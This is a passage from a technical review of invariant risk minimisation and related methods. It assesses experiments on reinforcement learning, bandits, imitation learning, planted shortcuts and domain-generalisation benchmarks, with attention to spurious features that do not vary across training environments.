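Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, keep IRM's constraint but replace the classifier with a policy. If $V^e$ is the expected return in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\max_{\Phi, \pi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} V^e(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} V^e(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

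Sonar and colleagues' algorithm gives each environment its own policy and acts on their average. It updates the policies in turn, each to raise the average policy's return in its own environment. Sonar and colleagues assume a diverse set of environments that differ through interventions which leave the best actions unchanged.

A policy that earns the highest possible return in every training environment satisfies the constraint even if the representation keeps the whole observation, just as a classifier that makes no training errors does. This is why both corridor policies satisfy it.

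Sonar and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a controller had to steer a linear system given accurate readings of its state and 1,000 distracting signals, which mixed the state variables differently in each environment. In the second, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with red and green keys in training and grey keys at test. In the third, a robot arm learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1 and was then tested on much stiffer doors.

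| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | Invariant policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 2 training environments | Cost | 97.7 | 78.8 |
| Linear system, 10 training environments | Cost | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| Grey keys | Reward | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Doors with friction 1.5 | Success rate | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The gains on the linear system are large, given that a controller with access to the true state has a cost of 32.1. The other two gains are small compared with the variation between runs, although the method's results with grey keys varied less (a standard deviation of 0.03, against 0.12). On the doors, ordinary training often produced an arm that pushed with the outside of its hook, which works less well on stiff hinges. With the invariant method, the arm learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs.

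The constraint is unlikely to explain the result with the keys. Both methods earned 0.94 with red and green keys, so both policies were about equally close to optimal in training. The difference on grey keys more likely comes from how the averaged policies train. Colour was also irrelevant here, since it did not indicate the best action.

The distracting signals in the linear system carry information about the state, but the method can reject them because the mixture changes between environments. If the mixture were the same in every training environment, a controller that relied on the distracting signals could be optimal in all of them.

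### The reward, given what the agent observes

In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study *contextual bandits*, a simpler form of reinforcement learning in which each action brings a reward but does not affect later situations. For example, a doctor might choose a dose for one patient after another. Their method searches for sets of observed variables that have the same relation to the reward in every training environment. Among the policies that use only such a set, it picks the one with the highest expected reward.

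A simplified version of their example shows when this matters. A hidden factor $U$ has a standard normal distribution, and the agent observes $X = \gamma U + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. One action earns $U$ and the other earns $-U$. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that takes the first action when $X$ is positive and the second otherwise earns 0.56 on average. With $\gamma = -1$, the same agent loses 0.56 on average. An agent that ignores $X$ earns 0 on average in both cases.

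The test for invariance rejects $X$ if $\gamma$ is 1 in one training environment and −1 in another. If $\gamma$ is 1 in both, $X$ passes even when other variables differ between the environments, and the method uses $X$ because doing so raises the reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues rule this out by assuming that any invariance in the training environments also holds in all other environments. They note that identical training environments would violate this assumption.

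Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the method on records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. The data came from research groups on four continents, and the team sorted these groups into four clusters to serve as environments. On the original data, the invariant policy did about as well as ordinary ones. In a second experiment, they replaced two genetic variables with an artificial predictor whose relation to the correct dose changed between clusters. They trained on three clusters at a time and tested on the fourth.

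The invariant policy beat the ordinary ones on most test clusters, and nearly matched a policy that was never allowed to use the artificial predictor. The exception was the third cluster, where the method failed to discard the predictor, possibly because the predictor's relation to the dose varied too little among the three training clusters for the statistical test to detect.

### Imitating an expert

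In imitation learning, the natural candidate for invariance is the expert's choice of action. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, assume that each observation combines a shared state, which determines the expert's action, with noise variables specific to the environment. Their training objective adds up five terms:

- the error in predicting the expert's action from the state representation
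- a penalty if a classifier can identify the environment from that representation
- the error in predicting the next observation
- a penalty on information that the state and noise representations share
- a penalty on actions that lead to situations unlike those the expert visited.

The method needs demonstrations from at least two environments with different interventions on the noise variables. If a spurious variable has the same distribution and the same relation to the expert's action in all of them, it does not help the classifier identify the environment. The first term then favours keeping the variable because it helps to predict the action.

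Bica and colleagues tested the method on the records of intensive-care patients, using it to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. They added variables that matched the doctor's decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% at test.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (ordinary prediction of the expert's action) | 78.3% |
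| Behaviour cloning with the IRMv1 penalty | 79.1% |
| Best of three other imitation methods | 79.4% |
| Invariant causal imitation | 85.5% |

The IRMv1 penalty slightly lowered the accuracy of each of the three other methods. The added variables also seem to have done surprisingly little harm. A variable that matches a yes-or-no decision only 10% or 20% of the time in training predicts the opposite decision well, but a policy that used it to predict the opposite would be right only 20% of the time at test. Behaviour cloning did far better than that, so it cannot have relied much on the added variables.

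Bica and colleagues also used simulated control tasks, with scaled copies of some state variables as the spurious features. Their method came closest to the expert's performance, while the IRMv1 penalty generally did not help and made training less stable. The theory in the previous section suggests one reason. The expert acted only on the original variables, so these were fully informative, and IRM's constraint does not exclude a policy that also uses the copies.

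*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) applies the IRMv1 penalty to the *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The agent is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If the discriminator relies on a spurious feature of the expert's behaviour, the agent learns to copy that feature instead of the skill. The penalty requires the discriminator to be optimal in several settings at once, which can be different experts or successive versions of the agent's own policy.

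Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit from the penalty on a navigation task with ten demonstrations, but the penalised version did better than the ordinary one in only 16 of their 32 comparisons, which covered four penalty strengths in each of eight configurations.

The results on simulated robots are stronger. With one standard imitation method, the invariance penalty raised a four-legged robot's average return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. A gradient penalty unrelated to invariance also raised it, to 3,292, so part of the gain may come from regularising the discriminator in any way. These robot tasks had no planted cue, so it is hard to tell whether the invariance penalty removed any spurious feature.

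### Which cues varied in the experiments

| Method | What stays the same across environments | What varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Prediction of rewards and next states | Background colour, camera angle, scale of a copied variable |
| Sonar and colleagues | The optimal policy | Distracting signals, key colour, door friction |
| Saengkyongam and colleagues | The reward, given the chosen variables | Strength of an artificial predictor |
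| Bica and colleagues | The expert's action, given the state | Scale of copied variables, camera angle, reliability of added variables |
| Ovinnikov and Buhmann | The best discriminator | Intermediate destinations of the experts |

None of these experiments included a spurious cue that predicted the reward or the expert's action equally well in every training environment. The closest cases are the robot model trained on a single background and the third warfarin cluster. Both results fit the theory, but the single background was constant and so carried no information in training, and the relation between the predictor and the warfarin dose varied somewhat. The experiments therefore show how well the methods use variation in a spurious feature, but provide little evidence about how they perform when the feature does not vary.

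### Perfect and imperfect proxies

In the corridor, the coin is at the right-hand end in every training level, so that end is a perfect proxy for the coin. If the coin were sometimes in the first cell instead, "go right" would fail in those levels, because the agent has time to reach only one end.

An agent that cannot see the coin has to choose the same direction in every level. The table shows whether an invariance method could detect a problem with relying on the right-hand end.

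| Displaced coins (blue walls, red walls) | Return of "go right" | Return of "go to the coin" | Does the reward for going right vary? | Does the best direction vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No | No |
| 5%, 5% | 0.95, 0.95 | 1, 1 | No | No |
| 2%, 10% | 0.98, 0.90 | 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| 2%, 60% | 0.98, 0.40 | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |

When 5% of coins are displaced in both environments, going right is an imperfect proxy, but its relation to the reward is the same in both, so an invariance test does not reject it. Going to the coin returns 0.05 more than going right, so the ordinary reinforcement learning objective favours the coin.

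The two lower rows show that whether a method can reject the proxy depends on what it holds invariant. When the displaced shares are 2% and 10%, a method that compares rewards can reject the proxy, but Sonar and colleagues' constraint cannot, because going right is still the best choice in both environments for an agent that does not see the coin. The constraint excludes the proxy only when the best direction changes, as in the last row.

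The standard test case is the platform game CoinRun, in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. If the coin is there in every training level, "go right" is a perfect proxy for "get the coin". No level distinguishes the two, and adding more levels of the same kind does not change this. If the coin is sometimes elsewhere, the levels that distinguish them may still be too rare to affect learning. Displacing the coin in 5% of levels gives about 50 such levels in 1,000, while displacing it in 0.1% gives about one, and "go right" then loses only 0.001 in average return.

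In Coloured MNIST, the spurious feature predicted the training labels better than the true one, so ERM relied on it. In the corridor, the reward depends on the coin itself, so no policy can do better than one that sees the coin and goes to it. But always going right can earn more than following the camera if the agent sees the coin poorly. Suppose 5% of coins are moved to the left and the agent's camera shows the correct side only 90% of the time. Following the camera earns 0.90 on average, and going right earns 0.95. Even when the camera shows the coin on the left, the odds are $0.95 \times 0.1$ to $0.05 \times 0.9$, or about 2 to 1, that it is on the right.

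This agrees with a result of Saengkyongam and colleagues, who proved that an agent that observes every relevant variable does not need invariance, because ordinary training on the pooled data gives the best worst-case policy. The proof assumes that every combination of observed values can occur in each environment. A perfect proxy violates this assumption, since the coin is never on the left in training, so the agent can fail even though it observes every relevant variable.

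### When the policy shapes the data

An agent's actions partly determine what it observes next and which rewards it collects, whereas a classifier's predictions do not change the images it receives. Even a test for invariance can give the wrong result if it ignores this difference.

In the earlier example with the hidden factor $U$, if the recorded data come from an agent that takes the first action whenever $X$ is positive, its average reward is 0.56 in the environment with $\gamma = 1$ and −0.56 in the one with $\gamma = -1$. Always taking the same action, whichever it is, gives an average reward of 0 in both environments. Only the relation between the agent's choices and $U$ differs, which makes the rewards appear to change.

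Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the records with weights. Each record's weight is the probability of its action under a policy that uses only the variables being tested, divided by the action's probability under the policy that collected the data. The resampled data then resemble what the restricted policy would have produced, which makes the invariance test meaningful.

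Past actions can also become spurious features. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the classic example of an agent learning to drive from images that include the dashboard. The brake light is on whenever the driver has just braked, and drivers usually keep braking for a while, so the agent learns to brake when the light is on instead of when something is in the road.

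Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes for five seconds in every fifty. Only two of the 500 decisions differ from the one before, so the rule "repeat the last action" is 99.6% accurate. A car that follows this rule and starts with the brake off never brakes. The rule may be about equally accurate in every town and in all weather, so data from several places might not expose it. It fails because the last action is now the car's own instead of the driver's, which is true even on the same roads.

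This is often called the *copycat problem*, and the usual remedies require the designer to know in advance that past behaviour is the misleading cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses this knowledge to train the agent without access to the environment. Other methods, summarised in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples or penalise the agent's use of past actions. In an experiment in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer goes further and removes eight spurious variables beforehand, so the pole-balancing agent receives only the four that describe the cart and pole.

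An agent that can act during training has another source of information, since its actions can serve as interventions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, first train a policy that can treat many different sets of variables as the causes of the expert's actions. They then use targeted interaction with the environment to find the right set. In the driving example, a policy that depends on the brake light would soon fail to stop, which would reveal the error. They tested this method only in fairly simple settings, with a spurious variable added on purpose.

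Exploration can only break correlations that the agent's actions affect. In the corridor, the coin stays on the agent's right until the episode ends, however much the agent explores. If the agent could jump over the coin without collecting it, the coin would be on its left, and going right would no longer earn the reward. Exploration would then have produced a situation, missing from the training levels, that distinguishes going right from getting the coin.

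## Controlled experiments on supervised tasks

In a controlled experiment, the researcher sets how well a spurious feature predicts the label in each environment, which makes it easier to tell why a method fails. Such experiments can test whether IRM fails in the settings where, in theory, it should. Because the researcher chooses how much each feature varies, the results don't show how common it is in practice for spurious features not to vary across environments.

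### Linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed six small problems for checking whether a method ignores spurious features. By default, each problem has five invariant features, five spurious ones and three training environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time, the spurious features are randomly shuffled across examples, so they no longer predict the label. An "oracle" trained on data shuffled in the same way shows the lowest error a method could be expected to reach.

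There are three basic problems:

- *Regression*: the inputs are causes and effects of the target, and the amount of noise differs between environments.
- *Cows and camels*: the animal determines the label exactly, and the background matches it in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples. The numbers describing the animal are a hundredth of the size of those describing the background.
- *Small margin*: the invariant features differ only slightly between the two labels, but in the same way everywhere. The spurious features usually differ much more, and by random amounts in each environment.

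The other three problems are rotated versions of these, in which every input mixes invariant and spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues later tested ERM and IRM with the information bottleneck added (IB-ERM and IB-IRM) on all six problems. The table gives their average test errors on the unrotated problems.

| Problem | Training environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
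| Regression (squared error) | 3 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Cows and camels | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% | 0% |
| Small margin | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% | 1% |
| Small margin | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% | 1% |

The small-margin problem is the closest match to Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Each spurious feature varies a great deal, but with only three environments, some combination of the five spurious features predicts the label equally well in all of them. IRM then does little better than guessing. The theorem's threshold is six environments. Aubin and colleagues tried between two and ten, and found that IRM came close to the oracle at about six. But the improvement is not reliable. The 14% error in the table has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so IRM must have failed badly on some of the 50 random datasets.

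The cows-and-camels problem is harder to interpret. Cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples in the three environments, so a classifier that used only the background would misclassify 42.8%, 50% and 42.2% of the shuffled examples. Aubin and colleagues measured errors of 43%, 50% and 42% for IRM, which suggests that it had learned only the background. Relying only on the background violates IRM's constraint, because the background's reliability varies across the environments. The theory explains why IRM may use the background as well as the animal, but not why it would ignore the animal.

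One likely reason is that the animal's features are so small that a classifier needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent learns such weights slowly. Another is that Aubin and colleagues tuned each method by its error on data from the training environments, where the background still predicts the label, and this favours a weak penalty. Tuning may also explain why IB-IRM fails with six environments while IB-ERM succeeds, since IB-IRM with an IRM penalty of zero is the same as IB-ERM.

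IRMv1 can also fail because of its penalty. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that IRMv1 can be unstable when the best regression weights change slightly, and that it sometimes generalises worse than ERM. A failure in a controlled test therefore doesn't by itself show that a spurious feature was constant across the training environments.

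### Coloured digits without label noise

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared four versions of Coloured MNIST that differ in how colour becomes correlated with the label. In the *covariate-shift* version, the correlation comes from selecting images whose colour and label match, and colour provides no information about the label beyond what the digit provides. IRM and ERM performed similarly on this version, but IRM did much better on the other three.

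The later version by Ahuja and colleagues has ten classes, one for each digit, and assigns each class a colour. In one training environment, every image has its class's colour. In the other, 90% of images do and the rest get a random colour. At test time, all colours are random. There is no label noise, and a network trained on images with uninformative colours reached 99.0% accuracy.

Li and colleagues used the same design to test their own method, the *invariant information bottleneck* (IIB). It looks for a representation $Z$ of the input $X$ that minimises

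$$-I(Y; Z) + \lambda\, I(D; Y \mid Z) + \beta\, I(Z; X),$$

where $D$ is the environment and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards predicting the label. The second penalises representations for which knowing the environment would improve the prediction, and the third penalises keeping unnecessary information about the input.

To estimate the second term, Li and colleagues train two classifiers on the representation, but give only one of them each image's environment as an extra input. If that classifier performs better, the representation contains a feature whose relation to the label varies across environments. Knowing the environment doesn't help when a feature is pseudo-invariant, so only the third term can remove such a feature.

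The two groups' test accuracies differ most for ERM:

| Method | Ahuja and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3% | 11.2% |
| IRM | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| IB-ERM | 71.8% | 58.5% |
| IB-IRM | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| IIB | Not tested | 74.2% |

Label noise cannot explain the difference, because neither dataset has any. The choice of validation data is also an unlikely cause. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on data from the test environment instead of the training environments, ERM rose only from 60.3% to 61.3% and IRM from 61.5% to 62.0%. The choice matters much more on the original Coloured MNIST, where IRM reached 67.0% when tuned on test-environment data and 16.5% when tuned on training-environment data. Because that dataset has label noise, a network that ignores colour scores worse on validation data from the training environments. Without noise, learning the digits improves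 accuracy in both training and test environments.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that used only colour would be right on 100% of images in one training environment and 91% in the other, since a random colour is correct one time in ten. It would average 95.5% across the two and score 10% at test. Their ERM network scored 95.4% in validation and 11.2% at test, so it had apparently learned colour and almost nothing about the digits. Ahuja and colleagues' network must have learned much more about the digits, most likely because the networks or their training differed, although Li and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

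This would also explain why IRM helped in only one of the two studies. A network that relies on colour alone violates the constraint because colour's reliability differs between the environments, so the penalty pushes it to learn something else. But a network that predicts the training labels almost perfectly from digits and colour together has a penalty close to zero, so IRM does little to stop it using colour.

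IIB's lead over IB-IRM is weak evidence that IIB is the better method, because its accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, twice the lead. The IB-IRM result matches Ahuja and colleagues' to two decimal places, including the standard deviation, so Li and colleagues probably copied it instead of running the method on their own network. Their tests of IIB with one penalty removed also seem to contain an error, because the test accuracies, 69.52% and 66.93%, are identical to those they report for a different experiment on photographs.

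In that second experiment, coloured lines across the photographs were correlated with the class during training and absent at test. IRM had a test accuracy of 42.7%, compared with 65.6% for ERM. IRM's validation accuracy was also far lower, at 63.8% against 90.1%, so the main problem was that it fitted even the training distribution poorly.

An experiment in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) comes closer to having a spurious feature that stays constant across environments. It used two labels, each with two colours. One design had four environments, with a single colour per label in each. The other had two environments, with each label's colours in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM in either design, while a network that saw only greyscale images worked perfectly.

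The theory predicts this result if the labels shared no colours. The frequency of each colour varies, but a rule such as "red or blue means the first label" would be correct in every training environment, so IRM could not reject it.

### Inferred groups and label balance

Chen and colleagues tested their two criteria for inferred groups, falsity exposure and label balance (equal label proportions in every group). Their example of unbalanced groups comes from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Models trained on it often rely on how many words the sentences share.

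Chen and colleagues split MNLI into majority and minority groups in the usual way, and the ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. If the meaning of a sentence pair favours neither label, the best estimate of the probability of label 0 is 74% in the first group and 15% in the second. A classifier that relies only on meaning cannot give both answers, so it violates IRM's constraint even though it is the classifier we want. Chen and colleagues proved that when the labels are unbalanced, every classifier that meets the constraint relies on the spurious features.

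The paper's own method, SCILL, is designed to satisfy both criteria. It starts with a reference model that predicts labels from the spurious features. If the model's predictions differ clearly between examples with different labels, SCILL splits the data at the median prediction. It repeats this within each part until the predictions no longer differ much between labels. It then weights the examples so that every group has the same label proportions, and trains with IRM or a similar penalty.

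If the reference model is perfect, the weights remove the correlation between the spurious features and the label from the whole training set. If the invariant and spurious features are also independent given the label, as Chen and colleagues assume, even ERM on the weighted data would ignore the spurious features. SCILL's gains may therefore come as much from the weights as from the invariance penalty.

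The first test of SCILL used digits with two spurious features, a colour and a small patch. The table shows test accuracy with the IRM penalty. The highest accuracy possible from the digit alone is about 75%.

| Method | Settings chosen on training-like data | Settings chosen on test-like data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| Majority and minority groups | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| The same, with a perfect reference model | 50.7% | 63.9% |
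| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL with a perfect reference model | 61.1% | 70.2% |
| The same, with deliberately wrong weights | 58.8% | 59.4% |
| SCILL without weights | 51.0% | 53.5% |

Comparing the two methods with a perfect reference model gives the cleanest test of a constant spurious feature in these experiments. In the majority and minority groups, colour varies as much as it can while the patch is equally reliable in both, and the labels are balanced. With settings chosen on test-like data, IRM reaches 63.9% on these groups and 70.2% on the groups from SCILL.

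The gap is wider in the other column, but part of the gap comes from tuning. The model chosen there for the majority and minority groups scored 90.2% in validation, the same as ERM, so the penalty probably changed the model very little.

On real text, the gains were smaller. Chen and colleagues trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is misleading. With the IRM penalty and settings chosen on data similar to the training set, SCILL reached 69.1%, compared with 64.9% for ERM and 65.4% for training on the majority and minority groups. Across four invariance penalties and three ways of choosing the settings, SCILL beat training on those groups by 2.3 to 8.2 points. Balancing the labels without changing the groups gave 63.9%, and SCILL without weights gave 64.3%, so both parts of the method were needed. SCILL also depended on prior knowledge, because the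 reference model used syntactic features people had designed to capture the shortcut.

### Planted shortcuts in text

In their text experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues vary the source of the spurious correlation. In every experiment, they train only a linear classifier on the output of a frozen language model, DistilBERT. This keeps the comparison between ERM and IRM simple, but does not show how IRM would behave if the whole network were trained.

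Grunenwald and colleagues created three kinds of shortcut in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions:

- *Caused by the label*: they inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", throughout each text. It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- *Confounded*: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word was a wrong guide to the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
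- *Selected*: they kept mostly texts in which an existing property, such as length or star rating, went with a particular label. These made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

All three correlations were reversed at test. The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then IRM.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
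| Confounded | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selected | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, though it scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. However, Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty strength using accuracy on data with the correlation reversed, which would not normally be available.

The results of that search are also less favourable to IRM than those in the table. For confounded shortcuts, ERM beat IRM at all four penalty strengths in all 12 combinations of dataset and noise level. This contradicts the paper's statement that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM, and makes the result for confounding less certain.

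As the theory suggests, IRM's advantage over ERM depended on label noise. On news articles with an inserted shortcut word caused by the label, ERM reached 80.7% without label noise, ahead of IRM's 73.3% at the penalty used in the main experiments. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRM reached 80.5%. A news article's text almost determines its topic, so without noise the inserted word adds little information.

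All the shortcuts in the main experiments varied between the training environments. To study smaller differences, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the average reliability of two shortcuts at 85% and changed only the gap between environments. A gap of 20 points, for example, meant reliabilities of 75% and 95%. IRM's accuracy tended to rise with the gap. A shortcut was constant only when the gap was zero, which made the environments identical. Unlike Chen and colleagues, who used the patch and colour, they did not test a constant shortcut alongside a varying one.

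One of two further experiments with more natural cues used short biographies. Gender matched the typical gender of the person's profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never at test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. The correlation between gender and profession was real, but Grunenwald and colleagues set its strength by resampling the biographies. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because each profession's vocabulary otherwise predicted the label too well for a model to rely on gender.

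The other experiment used actors' names in film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. When the name was misleading, a strong IRM penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

Part of this apparent robustness was overcorrection. With the strong penalty, adding Sandler's name to positive reviews made the classifier about 5 points more accurate on them, so it was still using the name, but in the opposite direction.

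## Benchmarks on natural data and the other reasons the method fails

In natural data, researchers don't control how well a spurious feature predicts the label, and they usually don't have a list of the spurious features. Benchmarks on such data can therefore show whether IRM does better than ERM in new environments, but they rarely show why when it fails to.

### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, published the best-known negative result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets, using a shared test suite called DomainBed. For each dataset, they held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. They trained 45,900 neural networks in total.

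They also compared three ways of choosing settings such as the penalty strength. The table gives average test accuracy under each.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
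| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM was 1.8 points ahead on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also don't regard the last row as a valid benchmark, since its results require access to the test environment.

ERM's strength came partly from a larger network than most earlier studies had used, and partly from data augmentation. The researchers randomly cropped the natural training images, altered their colours and turned some grey. This made colour and framing less useful for prediction, so if either was a spurious feature, augmentation would have weakened it for both ERM and IRM.

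The datasets also contained little for IRM to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all of them except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how an image determines its label. For example, a photograph and a cartoon of a dog are both labelled "dog". The earlier experiments on coloured digits showed that IRM has little advantage over ERM under this kind of shift.

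*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as photographs from new camera traps or tissue slides from new hospitals. These shifts can lower accuracy substantially. On the tissue slides, ERM's accuracy fell from 93.2% on hospitals seen in training to 70.3% on new ones. But IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where the researchers tested it. Results for six of the nine are below.

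| Data | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap photographs | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Microscope images of cells | Accuracy | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| Molecules | Average precision | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Tissue slides | Accuracy | 70.3% | 64.2% |
| Product reviews | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Online comments | Accuracy on the worst group | 56.0% | 66.3% |

IRM's one success, on online comments, probably has little to do with invariance. The researchers attribute it to their implementation, which drew extra training examples from the minority group.

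### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons mostly give similar results, but some are not new evidence. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, lists 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM on PACS, a DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but both figures come from earlier papers.

PACS is also no longer a demanding test. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear classifier trained with ERM reaches 98.6% on it using features from a large version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. This matches the best published result and leaves almost no room for an invariance method to improve on ERM.

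Outside image classification, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternatives to ERM on phone sensor data. No alternative was significantly better than ERM overall in either of its two settings, and several were significantly worse in one. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) compared methods on data with deliberately wrong labels, and IRM scored lower than ERM in all five comparisons at both noise levels. In the worst case, with 25% of labels wrong, IRM scored 37.6% with a spread of 15.5 points between runs, while ERM scored 65.0% with a spread of 0.4.

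IRM has done better in some applications. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) predicted harmful twisting vibrations in oil and gas drills from measurements at the surface. They treated each well as an environment and tested on wells from fields absent from training. IRM improved on their baseline by 8%, and a method that matches features across wells did so by 10%. However, the IRM model had several extra layers that the baseline lacked, so the penalty may not account for all of IRM's improvement.

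Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, applied IRM to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions from a larger model and tested it on reasoning problems from unfamiliar subject areas. IRM was 2.4 to 4.0 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on four benchmarks.

The choice of data mattered more. For their own method, Cheng and colleagues rewrote each training problem in four subject areas while keeping its logical structure. On three of the benchmarks, they also tried ordinary training on these rewritten problems, with no invariance method:

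| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary training on four subject areas | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |

With only one subject area, accuracy fell back to within a point of ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain in the last row came from seeing the same logic in different subjects.

### Why a poor score is hard to interpret

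If a spurious feature has the same relation to the label in every training environment, IRM and ERM will usually both rely on it and get similar test scores. But their scores can also be similar when the data contain no harmful spurious feature, or when researchers have tuned the penalty weight to almost zero. They can be similar even when a spurious feature's relation to the label varies, if invariant features predict the label almost perfectly and so bring the penalty close to zero.

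A score far below ERM's is even weaker evidence of a constant spurious feature. IRM can lose some accuracy by discarding a varying feature that offsets a constant one, as in the earlier patch example, but this seems unlikely to explain a fall from 29.9% to 8.2% on the cell images. A more likely explanation is that the penalty stopped the network from learning the task. Comparing accuracy on the training environments would help to check this, since a network that merely relied on a constant spurious feature would still do well there.

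### Predictors that pass the IRMv1 penalty

IRMv1 can also fail when the spurious feature varies and the data are unlimited. Kamath and colleagues show this with a two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, where shape and colour are each +1 or −1. Shape differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour differs from the label 20% of the time in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% at test.

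It is enough to consider predictors that give opposite outputs for opposite inputs. Let $a$ be the output when shape and colour are both +1, and $b$ the output when shape is +1 and colour is −1. With squared error, the penalty is zero in an environment where colour is wrong with probability $\beta$ if

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other gives $0.8(a^2 - b^2) = a - b$. So either $a = b$, and the predictor does not use colour, or $a + b = 1.25$. The second case gives a predictor with $a \approx 0.96$ and $b \approx 0.29$, which depends heavily on colour. It has a lower training loss than the best predictor without colour, so IRMv1 selects it when the penalty is very strong.

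| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very strong penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

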